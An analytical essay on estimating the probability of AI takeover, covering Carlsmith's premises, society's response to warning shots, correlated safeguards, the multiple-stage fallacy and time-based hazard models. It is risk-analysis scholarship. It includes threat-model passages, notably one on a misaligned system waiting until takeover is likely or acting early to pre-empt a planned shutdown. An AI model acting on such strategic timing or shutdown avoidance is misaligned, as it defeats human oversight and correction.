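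Carlsmith was only partly persuaded. In his replies in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he noted that the first powered aeroplanes flew a few hundred feet, and that crossing the Atlantic took longer to achieve. An almost-working version of a dangerous technology might do something alarming well before the finished version could do the most harm. But he found the comparison with six-year-olds more convincing, and thought there might be a similar gap between one generation of AI models and the next.

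The width of the band matters because a warning is more likely the longer developers take to pass through it. Suppose systems in the band cause frightening but containable disasters at an average rate of one every two years. If developers take two years to pass through the band, the chance of at least one such disaster is 1 − e^(−1), or 63%. If they take two months, it is 8%. The band corresponds roughly to the middle row in the earlier table of capability levels. If that row were removed and its 40% split equally between the low and high levels, the chance of failure in the weaker mix would rise from 24% to 32%.

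The rate of disasters may also be lower than the systems' abilities suggest. A system inside the band would by definition fail if it tried to take over, and Carlsmith notes that strategically sophisticated systems are less likely to make attempts that will probably fail. Such a system might wait instead, so a disaster inside the band requires a system to misjudge its chances or have a reason to act early, such as a rival system or a planned shutdown.

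The band's lower edge depends on how much it takes to frighten people into acting. Anyone who thinks societies are generally overcautious about new technology should expect a fairly small incident to be enough, which makes the band wider. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a reason to think a small incident would not be enough. In its model of a race to build very advanced AI, the winner takes nearly everything, so learning that a catastrophe would be worse than expected barely weakens the incentive to deploy first. People could therefore be thoroughly frightened and still carry on. A warning shot changes the race only if it is severe enough to make governments change the rewards, for example by making developers pay for the harm they cause.

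The upper edge depends on how well society can defend itself, which may improve as AI does.

### Stronger defences and weaker institutions

By the time a powerful AI system exists, the world will contain many other advanced systems that do not exist today. Aschenbrenner makes this central to his optimism. He expects specialised AI to defend computer networks, other systems to counter disinformation, and rival countries' military AIs to hold each other in check. He thinks it will be fairly easy to tell one system to fight another, even if aligning a system in general is hard. He argues that societies already contain powerful agents with bad aims, and that competition usually restrains them.

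He also expects the order of inventions to help. He thinks AI that plans over long periods is much harder to build than other very capable AI, so people will have years of experience and better tools before the most dangerous systems arrive. For example, a highly intelligent system that only answered questions might help researchers align systems that act.

Carlsmith agrees that such help is one of the main ways things could go well, but he doubts that competition between AI systems would protect humans. Humans compete with one another, and no single person rules the world, yet chimpanzees have no say in what happens to them. He imagines powerful AI systems that each try to maximise clicks on a different website. They might keep each other in check forever and still leave people with no power.

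He is also sceptical about setting one misaligned system against another. The people in charge would have to closely control the opportunities and incentives of the system they were using, which is nearly the same problem as aligning it. They would also be tempted to give it more resources and independence to help it win. The failures of different systems would not be independent either, because if nobody has worked out how to align systems that can plan and understand power, everyone who builds such systems will build misaligned ones.

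Much of this disagreement is about how long defences keep working. Carlsmith distinguishes two cases. In the first, people can build aligned systems that compete with the misaligned ones. In the second, they can't, but they still have other advantages, such as control over computer chips or better cybersecurity. He regards these advantages as a temporary fix at best if AI keeps improving. In the invented table, suppose that AI-assisted defence halves the chance of failure at middle capability, from 30% to 15%, but makes no difference at high capability. The response term then falls by six points in either mix, which removes a quarter of the risk of failure in the weaker mix (from 24% to 18%) but only about an eighth in the stronger one (from 51% to 45%).

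Society's capacity to act might also shrink. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that governments and markets serve people partly because they need them. People can apply pressure deliberately, through elections, strikes and boycotts, but a state also depends on its citizens for taxes, labour and soldiers, which gives it a reason to keep them educated and reasonably content. States that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. If AI did most of the work and generated most of the tax revenue, states everywhere could become less responsive in the same way, even if no AI system tried to seize power.

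People would then find it harder to correct mistakes. A strike achieves little if the employer can replace the strikers with software. Automated forces might carry out orders that police officers and soldiers could refuse. Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that one healthy institution could repair another, because each can influence the other. Governments regulate companies, but the tobacco industry spent decades using its money to shape government policy and public attitudes. If a government taxed AI companies to support people who had lost their jobs, its budget would come to depend on those companies.

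Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this scenario contains only feedback that makes the problem worse. In his view, it shows a society moving towards catastrophe without serious opposition, whereas history suggests that people would reinterpret what was happening, organise and fight back. They might do so early, because they would react to what they expected AI to do as well as to what it had already done.

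Jedlička's criticism is partly fair, since a forecaster who leaves out opposition has assumed that it won't matter. But Kulveit and colleagues do consider opposition, and they expect companies to counter it by using their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion. Jedlička calls his own historical comparisons mainly heuristic, and they don't show that opposition would be strong enough to succeed. The timing of opposition may matter more than whether it occurs. A protest movement has much more power while the economy still needs its members, so the same amount of public anger could achieve less in 2050 than in 2030.

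The same decisions can both improve defences and weaken institutions. A government that hands its network security and much of its military to AI may be well protected against a rogue system for years. But it will have fewer officials who understand those systems, and fewer who could refuse to cooperate if the systems went wrong. A forecaster who raises the chance of a successful response because of AI-assisted defence should therefore ask who would control the defensive systems.

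### Which failures society would let through

Changing the response term also affects later premises. Carlsmith assigns a 95% probability to the premise that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. Aschenbrenner assigns it 50%, and one of his reasons concerns society's response.

He argues that people would try very hard to stop an AI system with obviously terrible aims, and would probably succeed, as the Allies did against the Nazis. They would be much more relaxed about a system whose aims were slightly wrong, so an AI that does take over is more likely to have slightly wrong aims than terrible ones. His example is a system that maximises gross domestic product (GDP), properly understood, which might neglect opera. He thinks the result could be no worse than what humans do now, and perhaps better.

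To illustrate this selection with invented numbers, suppose that misaligned systems are equally likely to be blatant or mild, and that society fails to stop 10% of the blatant ones and 50% of the mild ones. The overall failure rate is then 30%, and blatant systems make up half of all cases but only a sixth of the failures. If disempowerment by a blatant system is always an existential catastrophe, and disempowerment by a mild one is a catastrophe 40% of the time, the probability for the catastrophe premise is 50%, compared with 70% without the selection.

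Carlsmith rejects the assumption that society fails mainly when it isn't trying. He thinks that in most cases where AI disempowers humanity, people would have wanted to prevent it and been unable to stop it. If society failed equally often against both kinds of system, the selection would disappear and the invented figure would return to 70%.

He also doubts that many systems would be mild in the relevant sense. GDP and human welfare rise together in today's economy, but a very powerful system that pursued GDP above everything else could break that connection. He fears aims that are unrelated to what people care about, like maximising clicks, rather than evil ones, and he expects this to be the normal result when a misaligned system optimises hard enough.

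Selection by capability strengthens this reply. In the first table, highly capable systems make up 10% of the weaker mix but account for 9.5 of the 24 percentage points of failure, or about 40%. The systems that society fails to stop would therefore be unusually powerful as well as, if Aschenbrenner is right, unusually mild. A more powerful system can push a slightly wrong aim further. His argument is much weaker if most takeovers happen because people are outmatched than if most happen because people don't mind them.

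Aschenbrenner's 50% for the catastrophe premise is harder to interpret than it looks, because he had already allowed for mildness in the disempowerment premise. He notes that his 20% there mostly counts catastrophic disempowerment, and that he would have put the catastrophe premise below 50% if he had included milder cases. His other reason could account for the 50% by itself. Evolution produced creatures with a sophisticated morality even though it was a crude process, so he suspects that AI might end up with values at least as good as ours, and would halve the probability of catastrophe for that reason. Carlsmith doubts that training a system to maximise clicks would give it anything like human morality.

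Anyone who borrows the 20% should therefore check which cases it covers before choosing a figure for the next premise. Using both the 20% and the 50% in Carlsmith's chain gives a total of about 1.4%, compared with 2.6% using the 20% alone. A reader can consistently accept the lower total only if they also share Aschenbrenner's optimism about AI values, because the 20% already excludes most of the mild cases.

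A forecaster who changes the response term should reassess every later premise. Suppose new evidence leads the forecaster in the invented example to expect society to fail to stop 70% of blatant systems and 90% of mild ones. The chance of failure rises from 30% to 80%. Blatant systems now make up 44% of the failures instead of 17%, which raises the catastrophe premise from 50% to 66% and the product to 53%. Leaving the catastrophe premise at 50% would give a product of only 40%. If society's response improves, the catastrophe premise may also need to be lowered. If society learned to stop every blatant system but did no better against mild ones, the chance of failure would fall only from 30% to 25%, but the catastrophe premise would fall to 40%, and the product would drop from 15% to 10%.

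## Combining several chances to respond

Society may get several chances to stop a dangerous development in AI, and a government that ignores one warning might act on the next. A forecaster who finds a single response term too crude can therefore estimate the probability of failure at each chance separately and multiply the results. This can be less accurate than using a single number, because the same society responds each time, so the outcomes are not independent.

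### Three warnings to one society

As an invented example, suppose three warning shots will come before it is too late, and an adequate response to any one of them prevents the catastrophe. The forecaster thinks society is equally likely to be responsive, acting adequately on 90% of warnings, or unresponsive, acting adequately on 10%. The chance of an adequate response to any one warning, considered alone, is 50%.

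A responsive society fails to respond adequately to all three warnings with probability 0.1³, or 0.1%, and an unresponsive one with probability 0.9³, or 72.9%. If the two kinds of society are equally likely, the overall chance that society never responds adequately is 36.5%. This is almost three times the 12.5% a forecaster would get by treating the warnings as independent, each with a 50% chance of an adequate response.

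The chain rule gives the same answer if the forecaster updates after each failure. Society has a 50% chance of failing the first time. That failure raises the probability that society is unresponsive from 50% to 90%, so the chance of a second failure is 82%. After two failures, society is almost certainly unresponsive, and the chance of a third failure is 89%. Multiplying 0.5 by 0.82 and 0.89 gives 36.5%.

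Now suppose society has to respond adequately all three times, perhaps because each warning concerns a different system, any of which could cause the catastrophe. The coin-toss method gives a 12.5% chance of three successes, so an 87.5% chance of failure. The correct chance of success is again 36.5%, so the chance of failure is 63.5%.

| Adequate responses needed | Chance of failure if the warnings were independent | Correct chance of failure |
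|---|---|---|
| One out of three | 12.5% | 36.5% |
| Two out of three | 50% | 50% |
| All three | 87.5% | 63.5% |

To see why the error changes direction, write r for the chance of an adequate response to each warning, and E for an average over the forecaster's uncertainty about r. For n warnings:

E[(1 − r)^n] ≥ (1 − E[r])^n

E[r^n] ≥ (E[r])^n

The left sides are the correct probabilities of failing every time and of succeeding every time. The right sides are what a forecaster gets by assuming independence. With two warnings, the gap between the sides is the variance of r, which can't be negative. In the example the variance is 0.16, so the chance of two failures is 41% instead of 25%. With more warnings, the inequalities hold because the curve xⁿ bends upwards, so the average of its heights at two points is greater than its height at the midpoint. The sides are equal only if there is one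 warning or no uncertainty about r.

Assuming independence therefore understates the probability of any outcome that requires the same result at every stage. If one success is enough to prevent catastrophe, then catastrophe requires failure at every stage, and the estimate of risk is too low. If society has to succeed at every stage to survive, the probability of survival is understated, and the estimate of risk is too high. In this example, the errors happen to cancel when society needs two successes out of three.

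The error also grows with the number of chances, because extra warnings do very little for a society that ignores nearly all of them. If society gets ten warnings and needs to respond successfully to only one, assuming independence gives a 0.1% chance of failure, while the correct figure is 17%.

### Safeguards that fail together

Safety engineers rely on defence in depth, which means having several protections that are each supposed to be enough alone. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) shows how much this depends on the protections failing independently. If ten protections each fail 10% of the time, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if their failures are independent, and one in ten if they always fail together.

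Dung and Mai compare seven techniques for aligning AI against seven conditions that might cause them to fail, and tentatively conclude that the techniques share many of the same weaknesses. Two of these conditions are a sudden jump in what AI can do and people's unwillingness to accept the "safety tax", which is what they must give up to make a system safe, often including some performance. The analysis is theoretical and doesn't cover institutions, but both conditions would probably weaken society's response too. A government that won't accept slower progress before an accident may also refuse it afterwards, and a sudden jump would leave every agency with less time to respond.

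They also argue that a less reliable safeguard can be more useful if it fails at different times from the others. Suppose a regulator misses 10% of dangerous systems. Adding a second body that misses 20%, independently of the first, leaves 2% undetected. Adding one that misses only 5% leaves 5% undetected if the regulator misses those same systems. A forecaster who sees two strong agencies should therefore ask whether both depend on the same minister or the same inspectors.

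AI-assisted oversight could make such failures more likely to occur together. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites evidence that AI models' errors become more correlated as the models become more capable, and that a model acting as a judge favours models that resemble it. Three agencies using similar models to look for dangerous behaviour might therefore all miss the same thing.

Responses can also work against each other. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) points out that some dangers call for tighter control, such as restricting access to the most advanced models, while the danger of concentrated power may call for spreading AI more widely. Suppose tight control gives society a 90% chance of avoiding rogue AI and a 50% chance of avoiding a seizure of power, and wide distribution reverses these figures. If each policy is equally likely, society has a 70% chance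 of avoiding each danger, and multiplying gives 49% for avoiding both, but the correct figure is 45% under either policy. Assuming independence makes the forecaster too optimistic here, even though society has to pass both tests. The inequalities don't cover this case because they assume that a society that is better at one test is also better at the next.

Forecasters can handle a shared cause by estimating the risk separately at each level of that cause and then averaging. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, does this for different levels of political will. He puts the risk of AI takeover at 7% under Plan A, which assumes the most will, and at 75% under Plan E, where hardly anyone makes a dedicated effort. A forecaster who expects several chances to respond can work out the result at each level of will before averaging across levels.

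### What goes wrong in the multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. He listed six things Trump had to do and gave each a 50% chance, for a combined chance of 1.6%. By the time Yudkowsky criticised this estimate, Trump had done the first four. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of doing the last two, but prediction markets gave Trump 74%.

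Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy and identifies three problems. People estimate each stage's probability without assuming that the earlier stages have happened, and even those who know they should rarely update far enough on a surprise they have only imagined. They overlook other routes to the same result. They also tend to give each stage a middling probability, so anyone can make an event look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages.

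The first problem is the same error as in the example of the three warnings. Suppose a candidate is equally likely to be strong, with a 90% chance of passing each stage, or weak, with a 10% chance. The candidate then has a 50% chance of passing any stage considered alone, as in Silver's list, but a 27% chance of passing all six. A candidate who has passed four is almost certainly strong, and has an 81% chance of passing the other two.

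Middling probabilities for each stage can make the combined estimate too low, even if the stages are independent. If an event has a 50% chance of happening and requires six equally difficult stages, each stage must have a probability of about 89%. A forecaster who is reluctant to go above 80% and assigns that to every stage will get 26%, or 11% with ten stages. Yudkowsky adds that this mistake is especially dangerous for people who have read a lot about overconfidence.

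The name has led some people to distrust the multiplication itself. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objects that the chain rule is true. In his view, the mistakes are treating optional stages as necessary and failing to condition properly. Before estimating a later stage, he says, you have to imagine a world where the earlier ones have happened and consider what you would have learned. In the example of the warnings, someone who did this would estimate the probability of the second failure at 82% instead of 50%.

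It is less clear whether forecasters usually get this wrong. Silver's estimate failed strikingly, but one surprising nomination is weak evidence of how often the method fails. Yudkowsky's other main example is Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, freezing people in the hope of reviving them later, will work. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were conditional, and that he had left out alternative routes because he thought one route was much more likely than the rest. He wanted to see more examples of the method before anyone called it a fallacy. In the discussion of his reply, a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, said the best forecasters there used such breakdowns all the time.

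Carlsmith concedes two weaknesses in his estimate besides the risk of underestimating correlation. The number of premises may affect the total, because people hesitate to give any premise a very high probability. The conclusion could also be true even if one of the premises were false. For example, developers might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, without the strong incentives his second premise requires. He therefore regards his total as a lower bound, though he says he would be much less worried if he learned that one of the premises was false.

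He still defends the method, because a very short list of premises can hide how many separate things must happen. In his replies to Soares, he gives the example of someone who wins the lottery and soon afterwards is struck by lightning while being eaten by a shark. Anyone estimating the chance of that should break it into parts. He argues that an argument has a true degree of conjunctiveness, which a good list of premises shows without adding to it.

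In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares replies with the rule of thumb that if people try to look reasonably uncertain about each of n steps, their overall probability will tend towards 1 in 2ⁿ. That is about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three, and Carlsmith's 5% lies between them. Carlsmith got about 5% from both his six-premise and three-premise versions, but he deliberately made his numbers consistent, so their agreement is weak evidence that the number of premises had no effect.

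Soares made the same comparison with his own quick estimates, which gave 77% with three premises and 69% with six. He suspected that both were too low. The extra premises lowered his estimate by eight percentage points, a real effect but a small one compared with the difference between his 77% and Carlsmith's 5%. That difference must come mostly from what they believe about AI and society.

### Survival as a chain

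Carlsmith also restated his argument in positive terms, to counter any tendency to treat low probabilities as more sensible. In the shorter version, he gives a 35% chance that the relevant AI won't be feasible by 2070. If it is feasible, he gives a 65% chance that safe systems won't be much harder to build. If they are, he gives an 80% chance that people will still avoid catastrophic disempowerment. Together these give about a 95% chance of avoiding the catastrophe.

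Soares objects that any one of those three pieces of good news is enough for survival. If each has a 50% chance, the probability of survival is 7 in 8, and with six steps it rises to 63 in 64. He suggests instead listing things that all have to go right for humanity to survive. For example, humanity might need at least twenty years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and a research culture that takes alignment seriously and handles it competently. Someone trying to look suitably uncertain might give these probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which leaves a 22.5% chance of survival. Soares says these aren't his own numbers. The example shows that the estimate can depend on whether survival or catastrophe is treated as the outcome that requires every step.

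Carlsmith replies that this depends on whether survival requires all three. People might survive with less than twenty years to prepare, and a mediocre research community might solve an easy problem. If humanity still had a 20% chance of surviving whenever at least one of the three was missing, the total would be 38% instead of 22.5%. The same criticism applies to a chain that ends in catastrophe, since including an unnecessary premise makes the estimated probability of catastrophe too low.

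Eli Lifland, another of Carlsmith's reviewers, objects that avoiding one catastrophe is different from reaching a lasting safe state. He compares the future of AI to a strategy game, where good players aim for a position they can expect to win from. Carlsmith's premises lead readers to ask how likely a particular system or group of systems is to disempower everyone. Lifland would rather ask how likely the world is to reach a state in which nobody will deploy a system that could do so. If that state is hard to reach, some of Carlsmith's premises may deserve very high probabilities, though readers will hesitate to assign them.

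Suppose twenty developers in turn become able to deploy a dangerous system, and society has a 95% chance of stopping each one. A forecaster who considers only one developer would estimate a 5% risk. If the cases are independent, the chance that at least one developer succeeds is 64%. If society's chance of stopping each developer is instead equally likely to be 99% for all twenty or 91% for all twenty, the average is still 95%, but the chance that at least one succeeds falls to 52%. Correlation lowers the risk here because society must stop every developer to avoid catastrophe, but the risk is still about ten times the figure for one developer.

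Carlsmith answered that the probability of reaching a good final state covers too much, including people misusing aligned AI and disasters unrelated to AI. But he agreed that it matters whether the world can reach a state where nobody deploys such systems, and said his report could have emphasised this more. Lifland responded that forecasters can ask which states are stable enough to prevent obvious catastrophes without asking whether those states are ideal.

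In principle, Carlsmith's chain already covers repeated attempts, because its damage and disempowerment premises concern all systems deployed before 2070. Lifland's objection is mainly that people answering the questions may forget this. If the estimate has no end date, the disagreement becomes one about the probability itself, since a society that stops every dangerous system until 2070 could still fail in 2071.

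*We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* uses similar reasoning to judge companies' safety plans. It lists eight conditions behind a plan Google published in April 2025 and says the plan fails if any one of them fails. If each condition independently had an 80% chance of holding, all eight would hold only 17% of the time. But suppose the world is equally likely to be careful, with a 95% chance for each condition, or careless, with a 65% chance. Each condition still has an 80% chance on average, but the chance that all eight hold rises to 35%. A list of eight necessary conditions is a good reason to worry, but multiplying their probabilities as if they were independent can exaggerate the danger.

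The same post recommends plans with few conditions and several ways to succeed. *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* describes Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher's preferred strategy, "Off Switch and Halt", as the one with the fewest conditions. But having several ways to succeed helps much less if they all depend on the same governments cooperating.

### Lists of ways to fail

A forecaster can also exaggerate the risk by listing many routes to catastrophe and treating them as independent. Ten independent routes with a 10% chance each give a 65% chance that at least one leads to catastrophe. But suppose every route requires AI that can outmanoeuvre human institutions. If there is a 20% chance that such AI exists, and each route then has an independent 50% chance of working, each route still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance that at least one works is about 20%.

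The cause is the same as in the multiple-stage fallacy, with the outcomes swapped. Survival requires every route to catastrophe to fail, so assuming independence makes survival look too unlikely. Small errors also build up. If each of ten independent routes had a 5% chance and the forecaster gave each 10%, the estimated total would be 65% instead of 40%.

Writers who make such arguments often leave out the numbers, which makes the error harder to spot. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2023) gives a disjunctive argument that AI capable of scientific and engineering work could quickly outperform humans at it. It holds that any one of many possible advantages, including speed and mathematical ability, would be enough.

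If that is right, a critic has to answer every item on the list, though one doubt can apply to several items. For example, someone who thinks slow laboratory experiments will limit scientific progress has a reason to doubt that either speed or mathematical ability would be enough. A long list makes the conclusion more probable only to the extent that its items could fail for different reasons.

### Sampling each premise separately

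In 2022, an entrant in an essay contest run by the Future Fund, a charitable grant-maker, tried to "dissolve" much of the risk from AI by accounting for uncertainty about each premise. The essay's headline estimate was a 1.6% chance of a catastrophe caused by out-of-control AI, assuming that advanced AI gets built. Multiplying the central answer to each question in the essay's survey gave 18.7%.

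The survey had 42 respondents, recruited from a blog and two online forums whose readers take an interest in AI risk. Fourteen described themselves as at least marginally expert. Respondents gave probabilities for a series of premises based on Carlsmith's. The essay's simulation then picked one person's answer at random, separately for each premise, and multiplied the answers together. It repeated this 5,000 times. More than half of the results were below 3%, and about 5% of them were 50% or higher.

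Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used the same method on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no aliens if there should be many civilisations. They pointed out that the average number of civilisations can be large even if there is a good chance that ours is the only one. If a coin toss decided between ten billion alien civilisations and zero, the average would be five billion, but there would be a 50% chance of none.

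But a catastrophe either happens or doesn't. If a coin toss decides whether its risk is 20% or 0.1%, the risk before the toss is the ordinary average, about 10%. The essay's 1.6% is instead a geometric mean of odds, where the odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. For the coin toss, this mean is the square root of the product of the two odds, which also converts back to a probability of 1.6%. The ordinary average of the essay's 5,000 totals was 9.65%, so the choice of average accounts for about eight of the 17 percentage points between 18.7% and 1.6%.

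The essay interprets its totals as probabilities in different worlds we might be living in, so the overall probability is the ordinary average of those totals. Forecasters have good reasons to consider a geometric mean when they are instead combining several people's opinions on one question. The author accepted that there was a case for either average and said the spread of results mattered more than any single figure.

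The sampling introduces a different error, because it separates answers given by the same respondent. Suppose one respondent gives 20% to each of six premises and another gives 90%. Multiplying each respondent's answers gives 0.006% and 53%, which average 27%. If each answer is instead picked at random from the two respondents, the average drops to 2.8%, because most of the random combinations mix optimistic and pessimistic answers, which neither respondent did.

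The effect in the survey was smaller but still large. When a commenter asked for a comparison, the author multiplied each respondent's own answers. The results averaged 17.3%, compared with 9.6% when the author mixed answers from different people. The author acknowledged that correlation was the method's biggest limitation, but didn't think an error of this size invalidated the method when people's estimates differed by factors of ten or more.

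The 17.3% is a better summary of what the respondents believed, though it may not be a better estimate of the risk. Some people may give high answers to every question because they are gloomy, even if the events have no common cause. Others may do so because they expect AI to improve suddenly, which would make several of the premises more likely at once. Separating the answers removes both kinds of correlation, but a forecaster would want to keep the kind that comes from expecting sudden improvement.

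The headline figure also depended heavily on a few very low answers. It rose to about 7% when the author removed the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question. After that, answers still differed by a factor of ten or more on only one question, whether misaligned AI would go on to disempower nearly everyone, which was also the question closest to society's response. Self-described experts gave about a three in four chance that people would fail to stop it, while other respondents gave about an even chance. The essay concluded that research on this question would do more than research on any other premise to show whether the risk is high or low. That conclusion is probably the essay's most useful result, and it doesn't depend on the 1.6% figure.

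### When alignment is hard

In his exchange with Soares, Carlsmith says that how hard alignment is seems largely uncorrelated with how well society responds. He thinks fast take-off and general incompetence are better candidates for a shared cause. He also mentions that Yudkowsky might be right in general, which would make several premises more likely together.

A response term measures whether the response is enough, so it depends partly on how hard the technical problem is. A badly run government doesn't make the problem harder, but the same government has to do more when the problem is harder. Suppose that after dangerous systems have been deployed, countries ban further work until researchers solve alignment, and that the ban has a 5% chance of collapsing each year. If alignment takes five more years, the ban has a 23% chance of collapsing first. If it takes thirty, the chance is 79%,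 even though the countries are just as competent and determined.

If short and long waits are equally likely, the average chance that the response fails is 51%. But the earlier premises make a long wait more likely. Suppose developers deploy dangerous systems 70% of the time if alignment is hard and 10% of the time if it is easy. If they do deploy them, the chance that alignment is hard is 87.5%, and the chance that the response fails is 72%. The probability of both a dangerous deployment and a failed response is then 29%, whereas multiplying the unconditional figures would give 20%.

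The difficulty of alignment could also help society respond, if it led weak systems to misbehave openly and this frightened governments into a stricter ban. That effect would have to be very strong to make up for the longer wait. For a thirty-year ban to be as likely to last as the five-year one, its annual chance of collapse would have to fall from 5% to less than 1%.

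## Replacing the single probability with a model over time

A ban with a 5% chance of collapsing each year is already a simple model over time. A forecaster can build a fuller one by choosing a path for AI capability, assigning a hazard rate to each point on it, deciding what a response changes and when, and adding up the hazard. Anyone can then redo the calculation for a response that comes six months later or works half as well. Engineers who assess nuclear power plants began replacing single probabilities with models over time decades ago and have published comparisons of the results.

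### How nuclear engineers added timing

Engineers estimate the risk of a reactor accident with event trees. A tree starts from a fault, such as a broken pipe, and branches at each safety function depending on whether it works. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of that sequence, as in a decomposition. The tree also branches on the operators' response. Acosta and Siu (1993), in *Dynamic event trees in accident sequence analysis*, observed that these trees treat operator errors much like hardware failures and often define them very broadly, for example as a failure to lower the reactor's pressure within a set number of minutes.

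They thought this caused two problems. The tree leaves out much of what makes an error likely, such as the crew's earlier decisions, so analysts can misjudge how one error depends on another. It also leaves out the different ways of getting a task wrong. At Three Mile Island, operators cut back the flow of emergency cooling water, yet risk studies rarely identified cases in which operators turn off a safety system they need. Siu notes in *Dynamic PRA for Nuclear Power Plants*, a paper for staff of the US nuclear regulator, that operators also disabled or isolated safety systems at Chernobyl and Fukushima. A government that responds to an AI accident with a crash AI programme of its own would make a similar mistake, and a branch labelled "no adequate response" would not show what the government did.

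A dynamic event tree lets events branch at many points in time. At each step in Acosta and Siu's version, a computer works out pressures and temperatures, then the possible states of the equipment, and then how the crew's diagnosis, condition and plans might change. The number of sequences quickly becomes unmanageable, so the program drops unlikely ones and merges similar ones. In a traditional tree, the analyst fixes the order of events in advance. Dynamic trees avoid this, which makes it easier to represent a system that switches back and forth between states, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Dynamic Event Tree Branching*. A ban might switch this way if governments imposed it, lifted it and imposed it again.

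*Modeling Operator Actions in Integrated Deterministic-Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (Dang and Karanki, 2014) distinguishes the classical method, which models whether operators act within the available time, from the dynamic method, which models what they do and when. In the paper's example, a pipe has broken and the crew must switch the cooling pumps to a new source of water before a tank runs dry. Half of all crews decide to do so within 6 minutes and 95% within 12, and the switch takes another 6 minutes. A computer then simulates the reactor with the switch made at several different times.

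The Paul Scherrer Institute's *Dynamic methods in PSA* compares the two methods for pipe breaks of this kind at Zion, a decommissioned American plant. The estimated frequency of core damage was 3 in a million per year with the static model and 0.6 in a million with the dynamic one. If the dynamic estimate is right, the static one was about five times too high. To keep the static tree manageable, analysts had used a few pessimistic scenarios to represent many possible accidents. In the static model, the largest breaks were the most likely to cause core damage, whereas in the dynamic model the chance was similar for every size.

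The gap was even larger in a second comparison. Lee, Kim and Heo (2017), in *Application of Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assessment Approach for Accident Sequence Precursor Analysis*, estimated the chance of core damage after a steam generator tube rupture at 0.23% with a static model and 0.018% with a dynamic one. But the dynamic model left out possible failures of the safety systems, which the static model included, so timing can't explain the whole thirteenfold difference.

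The Zion comparison does not show that response terms for AI are also too high. *Quantification of Dynamic Event Trees* (Karanki and Dang, 2016), the journal paper behind the comparison, describes its results as case-specific. Nuclear analysts also choose pessimistic simplifications on purpose, and AI forecasters have no such convention. A forecaster who imagines society restricting AI quickly will set the response term too low.

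Adding time to a model can also introduce errors. When Dang and Karanki divided the crew's response time into a few coarse intervals and counted the slowest 5% of crews as never acting, the estimated risk from smaller breaks was more than 23 times higher than with finer intervals. This error was larger than the one the dynamic method corrected at Zion.

### A capability path with a hazard attached

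*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) builds a model over time for a single AI developer. Its main inputs come from *How to pace the US frontier*, a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for how the US government could slow AI development. The group imagines that, at full speed, it takes 18 months to get from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It puts the chance of an irreversible AI takeover over that period at 75%, or about 40% if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it. The group gives these numbers "for the sake of example" and says it is highly uncertain about the speed of take-off and the difficulty of alignment. Gan presents the model's results as consequences of those judgments, not as estimates.

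The capability path runs from 0 at the coding milestone to 1 at the expert milestone. The developer's computing power doubles every six months. At full speed, half of that computing power goes to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. Better models speed up the research that produces their successors, so progress accelerates sharply, and the developer reaches the halfway point only after 15.1 of the 18 months.

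Gan then attaches two kinds of danger to the path. *State hazard* is the danger of operating a model at a given capability, and it builds up with every month the model is in use. *Step hazard* is the danger of advancing to a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet, and it builds up with every unit of capability gained, however long that takes. Safety research produces a stock of knowledge, S, which scales both down:

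hazard rate = (state hazard + step hazard × pace) × e^(−S)

Adding 0.69 to S halves the hazard at any given capability and pace. In the main version of the model, knowledge never goes out of date, so research on today's systems also makes every later system safer. Each month of safety research at the usual 5% share reduces all later hazard by 8.3%.

If a slowdown spreads the same progress over more months, the total step hazard stays the same, but the state hazard lasts longer. A slowdown can therefore increase the risk if nobody learns anything from it. Gan considers a rule that cuts capability research to 7.7% of computing power and stretches the 18 months to 30. If safety research produces no knowledge, the rule raises the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 80%.

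The race formula used a constant hazard rate. In Gan's model, the full-speed hazard rate rises from 0.0047 a month at the start to 1.20 a month when the developer finishes, and three quarters of the total hazard comes in the last three months.

### Working out what a late response costs

A reader can use this calibration without running the full model. A 75% probability of catastrophe corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.386, since 1 − e^(−1.386) is 0.75. Suppose a response halves the hazard from the day it takes effect and leaves the pace of development unchanged. If a quarter of the hazard has accumulated by then, that quarter contributes 0.347 and the rest contributes half of 1.040, or 0.520. The total is 0.866, which gives a probability of 58%.

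The table repeats the sum for other dates. The months come from Gan's equations for the full-speed path.

| Hazard already past when the response takes effect | Month | Cumulative hazard | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.693 | 50% |
| A quarter | 15.1 | 0.866 | 58% |
| Half | 16.9 | 1.040 | 65% |
| Three quarters | 17.6 | 1.213 | 70% |
| All | 18 | 1.386 | 75% |

Delaying the response by fifteen months raises the risk by eight percentage points, and delaying it another two and a half months raises the risk by twelve more. If a warning comes in month 12, a response lag of three months leaves a risk of 58%, while with a lag of six months the response has no effect before the period ends. The pattern is the same for someone who thinks 75% is far too high and starts from 25%. The same response then lowers the risk to 13% if it comes at the start, 16% if it comes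 after a quarter of the hazard, and 22% if it comes after three quarters.

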